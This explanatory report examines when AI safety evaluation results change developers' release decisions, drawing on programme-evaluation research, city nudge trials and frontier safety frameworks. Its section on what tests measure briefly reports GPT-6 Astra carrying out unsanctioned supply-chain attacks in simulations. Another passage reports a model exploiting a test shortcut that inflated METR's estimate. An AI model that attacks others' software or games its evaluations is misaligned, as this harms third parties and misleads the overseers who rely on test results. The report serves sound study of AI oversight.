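# When safety evaluation results change AI developers' deployment decisions

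## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to be used?

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test them for serious dangers before release and often continue testing afterwards. A *safety evaluation* is a test or study of whether a model can cause serious harm, whether it tends to misbehave, or whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or limiting who gets access. A *deployment decision* is a developer's choice about whether and when to make a model available, to whom (including the company's own staff), and with what safeguards.

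Developers and governments run safety evaluations largely to inform deployment decisions. Companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations for highly consequential release decisions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whether a test is used is a separate matter from its quality, since a company can ignore an excellent test or cancel a product because of a poor one. Research on the use of evaluations began decades before language models, among people who evaluated schools and welfare programmes and noticed that hardly anyone acted on their reports.

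### What the tests measure and who runs them

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, sort safety evaluations by the property they measure:

- Capability: what a model can do when testers push it as hard as they can, with good prompts, software tools and plenty of computing time. The abilities that matter here are dangerous ones, such as helping a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.
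- Propensity: what a model tends to do by default. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, meaning that it tampered with software on which other people's systems depend.
- Control: whether protective measures still work when the model itself tries to get around them.

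Most safeguard testing so far has also focused on human attackers. Testers pose as malicious users and try to talk or trick the model past its restrictions, a practice known as red-teaming. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records weaknesses in every system the institute tested. It also records progress: of two models released six months apart, one had safeguards that took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other's for certain kinds of malicious request.

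All of these tests measure the danger indirectly. To judge whether a chatbot would help with a biological attack, for example, evaluators give the model a fixed set of exam questions (a benchmark) or compare how well people do a related task with and without the model (an uplift study), according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but if it finds none, the testers may just not have tried hard enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

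Evaluation results also depend on how the test is run and scored. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which AISI raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. In another case METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete, first got roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test. Figures this uncertain nearly always leave room to argue about what a result means, and managers trying to meet a launch date have a reason to do so.

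The developer's own staff do much of the testing (first-party evaluation). A developer may also hire a contractor (second-party), or an independent body may do the work (third-party). The outside testers that appear most often are METR, Apollo Research, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can do rigorous and secure third-party work. Outsiders who get access to non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment.

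### What a developer can decide

A developer that gets a worrying result can cancel the model, delay its release to investigate or retrain, restrict access, add safeguards without changing the release date, or release it as planned. Restricting access could mean starting with a small group of vetted users, or offering the model only through an online service the company controls and not publishing its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone could copy them once they were public. If the problem surfaces after release, the developer can withdraw the model.

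Developers can combine these options, and the milder ones are easy to overlook. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who counted only cancelled releases would conclude that those tests were useless.

Releasing as planned is the hardest option to interpret. The company may have ignored the result, or it may have examined it closely and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that judgement before release.

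### Kinds of use

The vocabulary for describing how evaluations are used comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether public programmes work. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) mentions an early case from nineteenth-century Boston, where officials stopped testing schoolchildren after two years because nobody used the scores. Researchers began studying this problem after the 1960s, when the US Congress required evaluations of its new education and anti-poverty programmes and many of the resulting reports went unused.

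A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. A company plans to release a model to all its customers on 1 March. On 10 February, its biosecurity team finishes an uplift study in which volunteers with no biology training plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Among volunteers with the model, 40% produce a workable plan, compared with 15% of those with only a search engine.

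*Instrumental use* means that the result directly changes a particular decision. Robert Rich drew the distinction in 1977 and applied the term only when officials could document the specific way they had used a piece of research. With instrumental use, the company moves the release to April and spends the extra weeks building a filter for biology questions.

*Conceptual use* means that the result changes how people think without immediately settling any decision. Carol Weiss, the sociologist who did most to develop the idea, called it enlightenment. In the invented case, the model is released unchanged on 1 March, but the managers stop thinking of biological misuse as a distant worry. The plan for the next model includes a filter from the start, and a year later nobody can say which study led to it.

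*Symbolic use* has two forms, both of which Alkin and King trace to Karin Knorr in 1977. In the first, an official announces an evaluation to show that something is happening while the real remedy is delayed. In the second, the official cites data in public to support a decision made for other reasons. Some later writers name the two forms separately. *Defining evidence use* (Wanzer, 2021) calls the first symbolic and the second legitimative. Suppose the chief executive fixed the March date in January and nothing would have changed it. The company still describes the study at length in its system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards, as proof of its care.

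*Process use* is change that comes from taking part in an evaluation, whatever the result. Michael Quinn Patton named it in the 1990s, after people kept telling him that the process had mattered more to them than the findings. While designing the study, the biosecurity team might discover that the company keeps no record of suspicious biology conversations, and start keeping one before the first volunteer takes part. Alkin and King warn against treating process use as another type of use alongside instrumental and conceptual use. The term describes where a change came from, so process use can itself be instrumental (the new records) or conceptual.

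Patton, in *MISUSE*, credits Marvin Alkin with separating *misuse*, which concerns whether a result is used properly, from nonuse, which concerns only how much attention it gets. Our company would misuse its study if it announced that most novices with access to the model failed to produce a workable plan. That is true, since 60% failed, but it omits the comparison the study was designed to make. Alkin also recognised *misevaluation*, where the fault lies with the evaluator. If the team had given its volunteers twenty minutes and a version of the model that refused most questions, a reassuring score would have meant very little, and ignoring it would have been right. Alkin called the nonuse of a poorly done evaluation "highly laudatory". Whether a developer was wrong to ignore a result therefore depends partly on how good the test was.

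The line between use and misuse is not always clear. Alkin classed an evaluation commissioned purely for show as misuse, while Patton holds that justifying a decision after the fact becomes misuse to the extent that it is deliberately deceptive. Patton also distrusts what he calls mechanistic use, where a fixed score triggers a major decision without anyone exercising judgement. Many AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that specify which safeguards different test results call for. Patton's concern is in tension with part of their appeal, which is that a threshold written in advance is harder to argue away under pressure.

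Evaluators have never agreed on how much influence amounts to use. At a meeting in Malibu in 1987, Weiss and Patton argued heatedly over how often evaluations are used, but they were counting different things. Weiss looked for cases in which the evaluation was the only or overriding basis for a decision, while Patton accepted much less. Alkin attributed the difference to their work, since Weiss studied large agencies and legislatures and Patton mostly small local programmes. A still weaker standard, which *Intended Use of Findings* attributes to King and Pechman, requires only serious consideration by a person with the potential to act. In *Evaluation Use Theory, Practice, and Future Research*, Patton (2020) argues that no standard measure could fit every setting.

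He may be right about evaluation in general, but a middle standard seems workable for release decisions: a result was used if the decision would have been different without it, even if it wasn't the only reason. It isn't enough that "the board took it seriously", because a board can do that and still do exactly what it was going to do. Weiss's standard is too strong, since no company decides a launch on one consideration.

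### Proving that a result changed a decision

This standard is hard to apply because it refers to something that never happened. Alkin and King quote Donald Pelz, who saw the difficulty in 1978. If evidence persuades someone to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If the person had already chosen B and the evidence strengthens that belief, the use is conceptual. If the evidence helps defend B before a committee, the use is symbolic. An observer who sees only the report and the final choice cannot tell which kind of use occurred.

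The study may have caused both the delay of the April release and its new filter. But the filter may already have been on the engineering schedule, or a large customer may have asked for one, or the company may have been short of computing power until April and welcomed a respectable reason to wait. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what the company's plan was on 9 February.

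Sometimes a developer has no settled plan for evaluation results to change. *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address by Weiss, describes how organisations take small steps in many offices, each closing off some options, until they have a course of action that looks like a decision only in retrospect. AI development lends itself to this because developers often test snapshots (versions of a model saved during training), so results and release plans can take shape together over months.

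A safety evaluation can also be used when the model passes and is released on schedule. If the company would have held the model back at 40% and the study's result was 16%, the result informed the decision to release. Outsiders can see this only if the company wrote the rule down beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, asks evaluators to state which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger a particular action, such as shipping or not shipping.

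Public cases therefore differ a great deal in how much they prove. From strongest to weakest, the evidence that a result changed a decision can be:

1. A documented change of plan. A record from before the result states the plan, or the rule for choosing, and a later record shows the company doing something different. Another cause could still have intervened in the same weeks, but this is as good as it gets.
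2. The developer's own statement that the result changed the plan. The developer knows its reasons better than anyone. It also has an interest, since "we delayed for safety" sounds better than "we were late". The statement deserves more trust when it ties a specific finding to a specific change, or when making it costs the company something.
3. Sequence alone. The result came, then the change came, and nobody with inside knowledge has connected them.
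4. An outsider's assertion. A critic, a rival or a journalist without inside evidence says that the result mattered, or that the company brushed it aside. Outside testers know what they found, but they may not know what the company had planned.

On this scale, the general remark that companies added safeguards in 2025 "after" worrying tests is evidence only of sequence until one checks the reasons each company gave. Repairs to specific weaknesses are easier to judge. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by AISI and CAISI before release identified safety issues, which the developers then addressed. A developer cannot deliberately fix a weakness it does not know about, so the link from finding to repair is fairly secure, unless the developer's own staff had found the same weakness. However, a repair is weak evidence of whether the company would have postponed the launch if the repair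 had failed.

Even if every public case is read correctly, the cases may not be representative, because some decisions never become public. An engineer may retrain a model after a bad score, or a manager may overrule a warning, without anyone outside the company hearing of it. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Unreported fixes make evaluations look less influential than they are, unreported overrulings make them look more influential, and nobody outside the companies knows which is more common. The public cases can therefore show that a result sometimes changes a decision, and how, but not how often.

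## What has research on other evaluations found about when they are used?

Since the 1970s, researchers in other fields have tried to count how often evaluations change decisions by following up evaluations of schools, clinics, welfare programmes and government letters. They have usually asked the people involved, but more recently economists have also checked what organisations did afterwards. Direct influence on decisions is uncommon. According to *The Common Threads in Program Evaluation*, this direct, or instrumental, use is the least frequent kind and often brings only small changes, because those are more feasible.

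### Asking the people who decide

In a study published in 1977, Patton and five colleagues interviewed 60 project officers, decision-makers and evaluators about what 20 evaluations of US federal health programmes had changed and why. Cousins and Leithwood (1986), in *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, report that lateness made little difference to the use of these evaluations, the content of the findings mattered comparatively little, and use was not significantly linked to how appropriate the methods were. Use depended much more on leadership, interest and caring. Patton called this the *personal factor*, meaning that an identifiable person cared about the evaluation and wanted its answer.

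The finding is plausible, but the method could have produced some of it. The interviewers asked the same people whether an evaluation had mattered and why, so someone who remembered the evaluation as important would probably also remember caring about it. Twenty cases are also too few to show that timing or quality has no effect.

In work published in 1980, Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas asked officials in mental health agencies to assess summaries of real studies, and found that the officials applied two tests. The *truth test* was whether the research was trustworthy. A study could pass because its methods looked sound or because its conclusion agreed with what the official already believed. The *utility test* was whether the research helped, either by pointing to a practical step or by challenging the way the agency worked.

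The two ways of passing the truth test put unwelcome results at a disadvantage. A manager can accept a study with mediocre methods if it confirms their experience, but only strong methods can persuade them to accept one that contradicts it. In AI, most test results that should stop a release contradict someone's expectations, because companies don't usually plan to release models they believe are dangerous.

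### Twelve factors

Cousins and Leithwood reviewed 65 studies from 1971 to 1985, mostly in education, mental health and social services. They recorded each time a researcher had looked for a link between use and some feature of the evaluation or its setting. They sorted these features into twelve factors, six describing the evaluation and six describing the decision or the people making it. The table totals their counts across all the kinds of use they distinguished.

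| Factor | What it covers | Studies | Tests that found a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The evaluation** | | | |
| Evaluation quality | Rigour, sophistication and type of method | 27 | 69 of 91 (76%) |
| Credibility | Whether the evaluator and the process seem objective and believable | 17 | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Relevance | Fit with what the decision-maker needs to know | 18 | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Communication quality | Clarity, advocacy and reach of the reporting | 21 | 63 of 171 (37%) |
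| Findings | Whether results are positive, expected and practical | 19 | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Timeliness | Whether results arrive in time for the decision | 8 | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| **The decision setting** | | | |
| Information needs | How much, and what kind of, information people want | 12 | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Decision characteristics | The type and importance of the decision | 24 | 76 of 111 (68%) |
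| Political climate | Rivalries, budget fights and dependence on sponsors | 10 | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Competing information | What people know from experience, staff or peers | 14 | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Personal characteristics | The decision-maker's role, experience and style | 23 | 64 of 208 (31%) |
| Commitment or receptiveness | Attitudes to evaluation and involvement in it | 15 | 33 of 35 (94%) |

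Cousins and Leithwood ranked the factors by multiplying the number of studies of each by the share of tests that found a link to evaluation use. On that index, evaluation quality ranks first, decision characteristics second and timeliness last. But a factor can rank high simply because many researchers studied it. Political climate ranks seventh, even though every test found a link, because only ten studies covered it.

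The percentages are a better guide to how consistent the evidence is, but they are also biased. Researchers who write case studies describe the influences they noticed and often leave out those that made no difference, which inflates the percentages for factors studied mainly through cases. Allowing for this bias, the setting seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the report.

*Timeliness* ranked last mostly because few researchers examined it. Seven of the eight studies on it found that prompt results got more use, including two studies of congressional staff. Patton's was the only exception. Timing seemed less important for conceptual use, where only one of three tests found a link. That may be because a result that arrives too late for one decision can still change how people think about the next, but three tests are too few to establish that timing matters less for this kind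 of use.

The evidence that credibility increases use is mixed. Several studies found that an evaluator's reputation, title or evident belief in the work increased use, and that people made less use of data they considered inappropriate. However, most tests found no link between credibility and use. Many of these were simulations in which volunteers read invented reports, but even among tests of real or simulated decisions, only 7 of 17 found a link. The evidence on rigour is also mixed. Sophisticated methods were associated with more use in some studies but hindered it in others.

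The pattern for *findings* is clearer, and more worrying for safety evaluation. In nine studies, decision-makers accepted results that matched their expectations and tended to ignore those that did not, often turning to other information instead. Only two studies found that surprising results got more use. This is what Weiss and Bucuvalas's truth test would predict. *Competing information* helps explain how people set a result aside, because they can rely on what they have seen for themselves. A school principal who watches lessons every week has less need of a test report, and may have good reason to doubt it.

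Later reviewers kept the framework and gave more weight to the relationship between evaluators and users. *Research on evaluation use* (Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 41 studies from 1986 to 2005 that met its minimum quality standards. It added evaluator competence to the list of factors, along with a third category, stakeholder involvement, meaning the participation of people with an interest in the programme. It concluded that engagement and communication between evaluators and their clients were critical to meaningful use. *Mapping Evaluation Use* (Searle, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) drew on 47 later studies and sorted the influences into five groups that still look much like the earlier lists after fifty years: resources, stakeholder characteristics, evaluation characteristics, evaluator characteristics, and the social and political environment.

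Researchers have studied stakeholder involvement extensively but have produced less firm evidence than its popularity suggests. In *Methods Used in Empirical Studies of Stakeholder Involvement in Program Evaluation*, Brandon and Fukunaga searched 7,580 publications and examined 43 peer-reviewed articles closely. Daigneault notes in *Taking stock of four decades of quantitative research on stakeholder participation* that only a minority of studies of participation and use are quantitative. People who already intend to use an evaluation are more likely to take part in it, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that participation causes use. Cousins and Leithwood also warned that users might take over the process and compromise the evaluator's objectivity.

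These reviews have the same weaknesses as the studies they cover. Of the 65 studies in the 1986 review, 35 examined past evaluations, relying mainly on memory. Only nine followed events over time, and Cousins and Leithwood judged that even those ended too soon to capture the full effect. The other 21 were simulations. Some of these counted agreement with the evaluator's recommendations as use, although a manager can learn a lot from a report and still reject its recommendations. The median sample was 60. Such research can suggest what to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how much any factor changes the chance that an organisation will act.

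### What thirty cities did with their own experiments

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) avoided much of this trouble by checking what organisations did. It studied 73 randomised trials that departments in 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The team specialises in *nudges*, small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence behaviour without compelling it. In a typical trial, the city sent some residents a standard letter about an unpaid fine and others a simpler version, then compared how many paid.

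Few evaluations have had conditions as favourable for use as these city nudge trials. The changes were cheap, and city staff helped design them. Most legal and political objections had come up before the trials began. Afterwards, the team gave each city a short, non-technical report and a presentation. On average, the nudges raised the city's target outcome by 1.9 percentage points, from a baseline of about 15%.

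Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year contacting every department to ask whether it had used the tested nudge since the trial. Where possible, they also obtained the current letter or email. The cities had adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27%, close to the 32% that 118 researchers, practitioners and others had predicted on average. The respondents did much worse at predicting which nudges the cities would adopt. The counts and predictions below come from a policy brief with the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024).

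| Type of trial | Nudges the cities adopted | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 (25%) | 11% |
| Positive but not significant | 6 of 24 (25%) | 23% |
| Positive and significant | 10 of 33 (30%) | 47% |
| New communication | 6 of 52 (12%) | 30% |
| Existing communication | 14 of 21 (67%) | 41% |

Cities were barely more likely to adopt a nudge that clearly worked than one that did nothing. Adoption rose with effect size, from 17% of nudges in the bottom third to 28% in the middle third and 38% in the top third, but with so few trials this trend could be due to chance. Larger cities adopted 32% of nudges, compared with 22% for smaller ones. Departments that still employed someone who had worked on the trial adopted 33%, compared with 19% for those that didn't, though again the difference was not statistically significant.

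Whether a city kept a nudge depended largely on whether it had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities kept the nudge two-thirds of the time when they had, but nearly always dropped it when the department had created the communication for the experiment. Two of the dropped nudges had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

### The case for organisational inertia

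DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap to *organisational inertia*, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its routines already cover. They divide adoption into two steps. The department first has to send something, which requires staff, a schedule and someone's attention, and then has to choose the wording. An annual tax notice already goes out routinely, so the department only has to choose the wording. A letter created for an experiment is not part of any routine once the experiment ends, so the department has to take both steps.

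The lack of a postage budget for new letters probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap was nearly identical for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Departments that already wrote to residents might be better run, but differences between cities can't explain the gap, which was just as large when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Officials might also have had more faith in the nudges they added to existing letters, though one would expect them to have been more enthusiastic about new communications, which take more work to set up. The gap also did not shrink when the researchers controlled for the policy area, the seniority of the staff and other features.

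This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because nobody randomly assigned cities to have existing letters. Departments with existing letters also tended to post more forms online, so some unmeasured difference between departments may remain. Still, two further results fit the inertia account well. When cities did not adopt a nudge in a new communication, they always sent nothing at all rather than a letter with plainer wording. Where a letter already existed, the evidence did matter, as cities adopted 9 of the 10 nudges with significant positive results and 5 of the other 11. Subtracting these from the totals shows that cities adopted only 1 of the 23 nudges with significant positive results in new communications.

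The cities used evidence when a routine prompted them to make a choice, but without that prompt they mostly never got as far as choosing. Forgetting doesn't seem to have been the problem, since years later 14 of the 15 staff contacts who mentioned remembering the result recalled it correctly.

The researchers also surveyed officials about 25 trials in which the city had not adopted a successful nudge, along with 45 officials from other cities. Both groups said priority from decision-makers would help most, and stronger evidence and reminders would help least. One respondent said evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so unless a manager expects it, "it falls off their priority list". This evidence is also self-reported, but it agrees with Patton's personal factor and comes from people explaining particular failures to act.

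If the cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, the trials would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The actual improvement was 0.89 points, about a third of that. Both figures assume that the effects would last. Almost all the loss came from new communications, where the cities gained 0.32 of a possible 2.48 points, compared with 2.31 of a possible 3.24 for existing communications.

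Some trials seem to have influenced more than the nudge that the city tested. After 22% of the trials, staff said that the city had used similar nudges elsewhere or run more experiments of its own. This wider influence was more common after trials with significant results, but no more common where the letter already existed. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because it relies on what staff chose to mention. It still suggests that strong evidence can have conceptual use, or lead an organisation to run its own tests, even when the organisation does not keep the specific change.

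### When informing people was enough

A Brazilian experiment by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, published in 2021, had a more hopeful result. It covered 1,465 municipalities whose mayors attended a conference. The researchers invited a random selection of the mayors to a session on reminder letters for taxpayers. The session presented evidence that the letters were cost-effective and provided a template that mentioned the deadline, the risk of fines or audits, and the fact that other people pay. When the researchers asked every municipality 15 to 24 months later whether it sent such reminders, those whose mayors had been invited were more likely to do so. Because the invitations were random, the difference can be attributed to the information, whereas none of the interview studies could establish cause and effect.

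Both results can be true. The American staff already knew what their trials had shown, so more information could not have helped them much. The Brazilian mayors learned something new and had the power to order a letter sent. Evidence seems to change decisions when a lack of information is the obstacle and the evidence reaches someone with the power to act.

Inertia may have played a part in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of the municipalities already sending a letter to adopt the recommended wording, but only about 3% of the rest to adopt the letter or the wording. The 42% figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 21 percentage points. Nobody had asked the municipalities what they were sending before the conference, and a different model, in which the session led some of them to adopt the letter and the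 wording together, fits the data about as well. Michael Kremer and colleagues found a similar pattern among development projects that the US government's aid agency had funded. Projects that used existing distribution channels were three times as likely to reach wide adoption, though those channels may also have been cheaper.

### Disagreement over the problem itself

The city trials took place after officials had agreed on a goal, such as getting more people to pay their fines. Many evaluations take place during a dispute about the goal itself. *Knowledge Exchange Processes in Organizations and Policy Arenas* (Contandriopoulos, Lemire and colleagues, 2010), a review of research on how organisations and governments use knowledge, calls this *issue polarisation*. Polarisation is low when the potential users agree that a problem exists, on how much it matters compared with other problems, and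 on how to judge a solution, and it grows as they agree less.

A good study can settle technical arguments when polarisation is low, but when it is high, each side uses evidence to impose its view and instrumental use declines. The same review concludes that perceived legitimacy increases use, but scientific validity alone does not. Users have limited attention and many sources of information, so they weigh a sound study against experience, interests and advice from colleagues. They tend to ignore, contradict or strongly doubt results that go against their preferences.

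Damien Contandriopoulos and Astrid Brousselle applied this argument to evaluation in 2012 and added a second dimension, whether the evaluators or the users bear most of the costs. Brousselle's summary in *Evaluation use and the importance of mapping the context* (2026) is that the context determines use more than the evaluation process does. Users are far more likely to use an evaluation when they are willing to bear most of the costs. If there is little disagreement but the evaluators bear the costs, the report probably goes unused, a situation the two researchers call "the knowledge-driven swamp". Like Alkin, they attribute the disagreement between Patton and Weiss to their having worked in different settings.

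The argument is useful, but there is less evidence for it than its two-way map suggests. Contandriopoulos and colleagues classed 44% of the documents they reviewed as mostly or exclusively theoretical. Polarisation is also hard to measure in advance, and labelling a dispute polarised only after people have rejected the evidence does not explain why they rejected it. The three questions are more helpful because one can ask them before a result arrives. For a model release, they are whether biological misuse is a real danger, how it ranks against other priorities, and what test result would make the remaining risk acceptable. A company's managers could agree on the first and still disagree widely about the third. A capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards, is an attempt to settle the third question beforehand.

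### How much of this applies to an AI company

Most evidence on when evaluations are used comes from public programmes. Kupiec, Celińska-Janowicz and Pattyn (2023), in *Understanding evaluation use from an organisational perspective*, found that theories of how organisations work still play little part in explaining evaluation use. The theories they reviewed mainly concern public bodies, charities, international organisations and social enterprises, which often evaluate because a funder requires it or to appear legitimate. An AI developer usually pays for its own tests, and its managers can change the product within days, which should make it easier to act directly on the results.

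Firms don't always act on evaluation results, even when they could profit from doing so. DellaVigna and colleagues know of no comprehensive record of what firms do with their experiments, and the examples they list are mixed. A US car rental company tested prices that varied with the age of the car, and none of the ten sites in the study adopted them. Researchers told 132 football manufacturers in Pakistan about a more efficient production method, and 14% adopted it. Indian textile plants did better, still using 46% of the 38 management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. The firms in all three cases stood to gain from the change. Acting on a safety result often puts a company at a disadvantage, so companies may act on safety results less often than these examples suggest.

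The bias against unwelcome results should also affect AI developers, because it appears in studies of many kinds of organisation and these companies have plenty of other information that can compete with a test result. An engineer who has used a model every day for a month without incident has a vivid reason to doubt a test result indicating that it is dangerous. Evaluations at AI developers should also be more likely to be used when a powerful person wants the answer. Patton's interviews, the survey of city officials and the experiment with Brazilian mayors all support this finding, using different methods. For a developer, it therefore matters whether the person who receives the result can stop or change the release.

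Adoption rates from this research, such as the 27% of nudges that American cities kept, are not a good guide to how often AI developers will act on safety evaluations. The stakes are far higher in AI, and some studies in the 1986 review found that people made more use of evaluations when a decision was important. But delaying a model also costs much more than rewording a letter, which would make developers less likely to act. None of the research shows which effect is stronger.

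Findings on timing and involvement also need care when applied to AI developers. A school programme can use a late report the following year, but a release happens on a particular day, so lateness could matter more to a developer than it did in Patton's cases. In-house evaluators already work alongside the people who decide, so more contact may add little to their influence. It may also increase the risk Cousins and Leithwood identified, that evaluators lose their independence.

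Inertia probably affects AI companies too, but often in the opposite direction. When a city department did nothing after a trial, the new letter fell out of use, whereas if an AI company does nothing after a test and the launch date is already set, the model is released. If this is right, a result that calls for adjusting a filter the company already runs should often take effect, because someone maintains that filter and will be updating it anyway. A result that calls for a new kind of safeguard is less likely to take effect, and one that calls for stopping the launch is the least likely.

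A company can reverse that default. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that some online platforms automatically adopt whichever version of a page wins a test. They note that only such systems remove the barrier entirely, because elsewhere somebody still has to act on the result. The AI equivalent would be a rule that a model cannot be released until it has passed its evaluation. Inertia would then favour caution, because the model would stay unreleased unless someone decided to release it.

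## How is a test result supposed to reach a release decision?

A frontier safety framework can work as a rule of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 METR proposal. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a deployment.

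### From the test to the decision

In the invented uplift study, 40% of novices succeeded with the model and 15% with only a search engine. The team first has to turn this result into a document that an executive can act on. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report that combines test results, safeguards and their own reasoning. They then collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. At OpenAI, a preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

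Next, someone has to decide whether the result crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use them. OpenAI's equivalent, which METR quotes, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Neither definition includes a percentage, so a gap of 25 points doesn't determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the volunteers without the model had used last year's chatbot, the study would have understated the danger by OpenAI's definition, because they would have had more help than anyone had in 2021.

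The result then goes to those who review it and those who decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the reviewing role to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. Google DeepMind's rule requires approval of a *safety case*, a documented argument that the model is safe enough to release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google DeepMind also provides for outside parties to advise "where required or appropriate".

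| Company | What comes before the decision | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Experts draft a Risk Report, and others comment on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision, and in one situation must approve the report |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | OpenAI's leadership | A board committee on safety and security oversees the decisions |
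| Google DeepMind | Staff document a safety case | An internal governance body | Outside parties may advise |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy, and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint members of the board. OpenAI explained when it introduced the current version of its framework that its advisory group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership can reject this advice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the company's April 2026 revision, found that the new governance section was thin and that the framework still relied on internal judgement.

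At Anthropic and OpenAI, test results reach people with the power to act on them, which the research on other evaluations suggests is important. Those people are also responsible for their company's revenue and competitive position.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Executives normally approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that step and have 30 days to comment.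 Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, but for now a reviewer's objection may arrive after the decision it concerns.

### Thresholds and overall judgements

Frameworks follow two designs, though companies often mix them. In a *threshold rule*, a company specifies a level of danger and the protection that must be in place once a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version with two measurements, one of the risk and one of how well the safeguards work. If the first reaches its limit, the second must reach a corresponding level, and if it can't, the company pauses.

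OpenAI's framework is close to this design. OpenAI cannot release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability, a rating OpenAI first gave in September 2026, needs such safeguards during development as well. However, the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds.

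In the other design, an *overall judgement*, the company considers the model's abilities, its tendencies and the safeguards together and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind uses both designs. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, identify which dangers need attention, but Google DeepMind (2025) also describes "holistic assessments" in which the company explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable.

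A threshold rule still requires judgement, because someone must decide what "sufficiently" means. Managers can argue that a model falls short of the threshold, but the rule makes it harder to argue that crossing it doesn't matter.

### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold Anthropic could not rule out

The best-known use of a threshold rule came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 combined a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights with a deployment standard to prevent misuse. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

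Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution because, unlike with previous models, it could no longer rule out this ability. It had not concluded that the model had the ability. Since a revision in October 2024, the policy had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so uncertain results counted against the model. If the policy had instead required proof that a model had reached the threshold, the same tests would have left the weaker safeguards in place.

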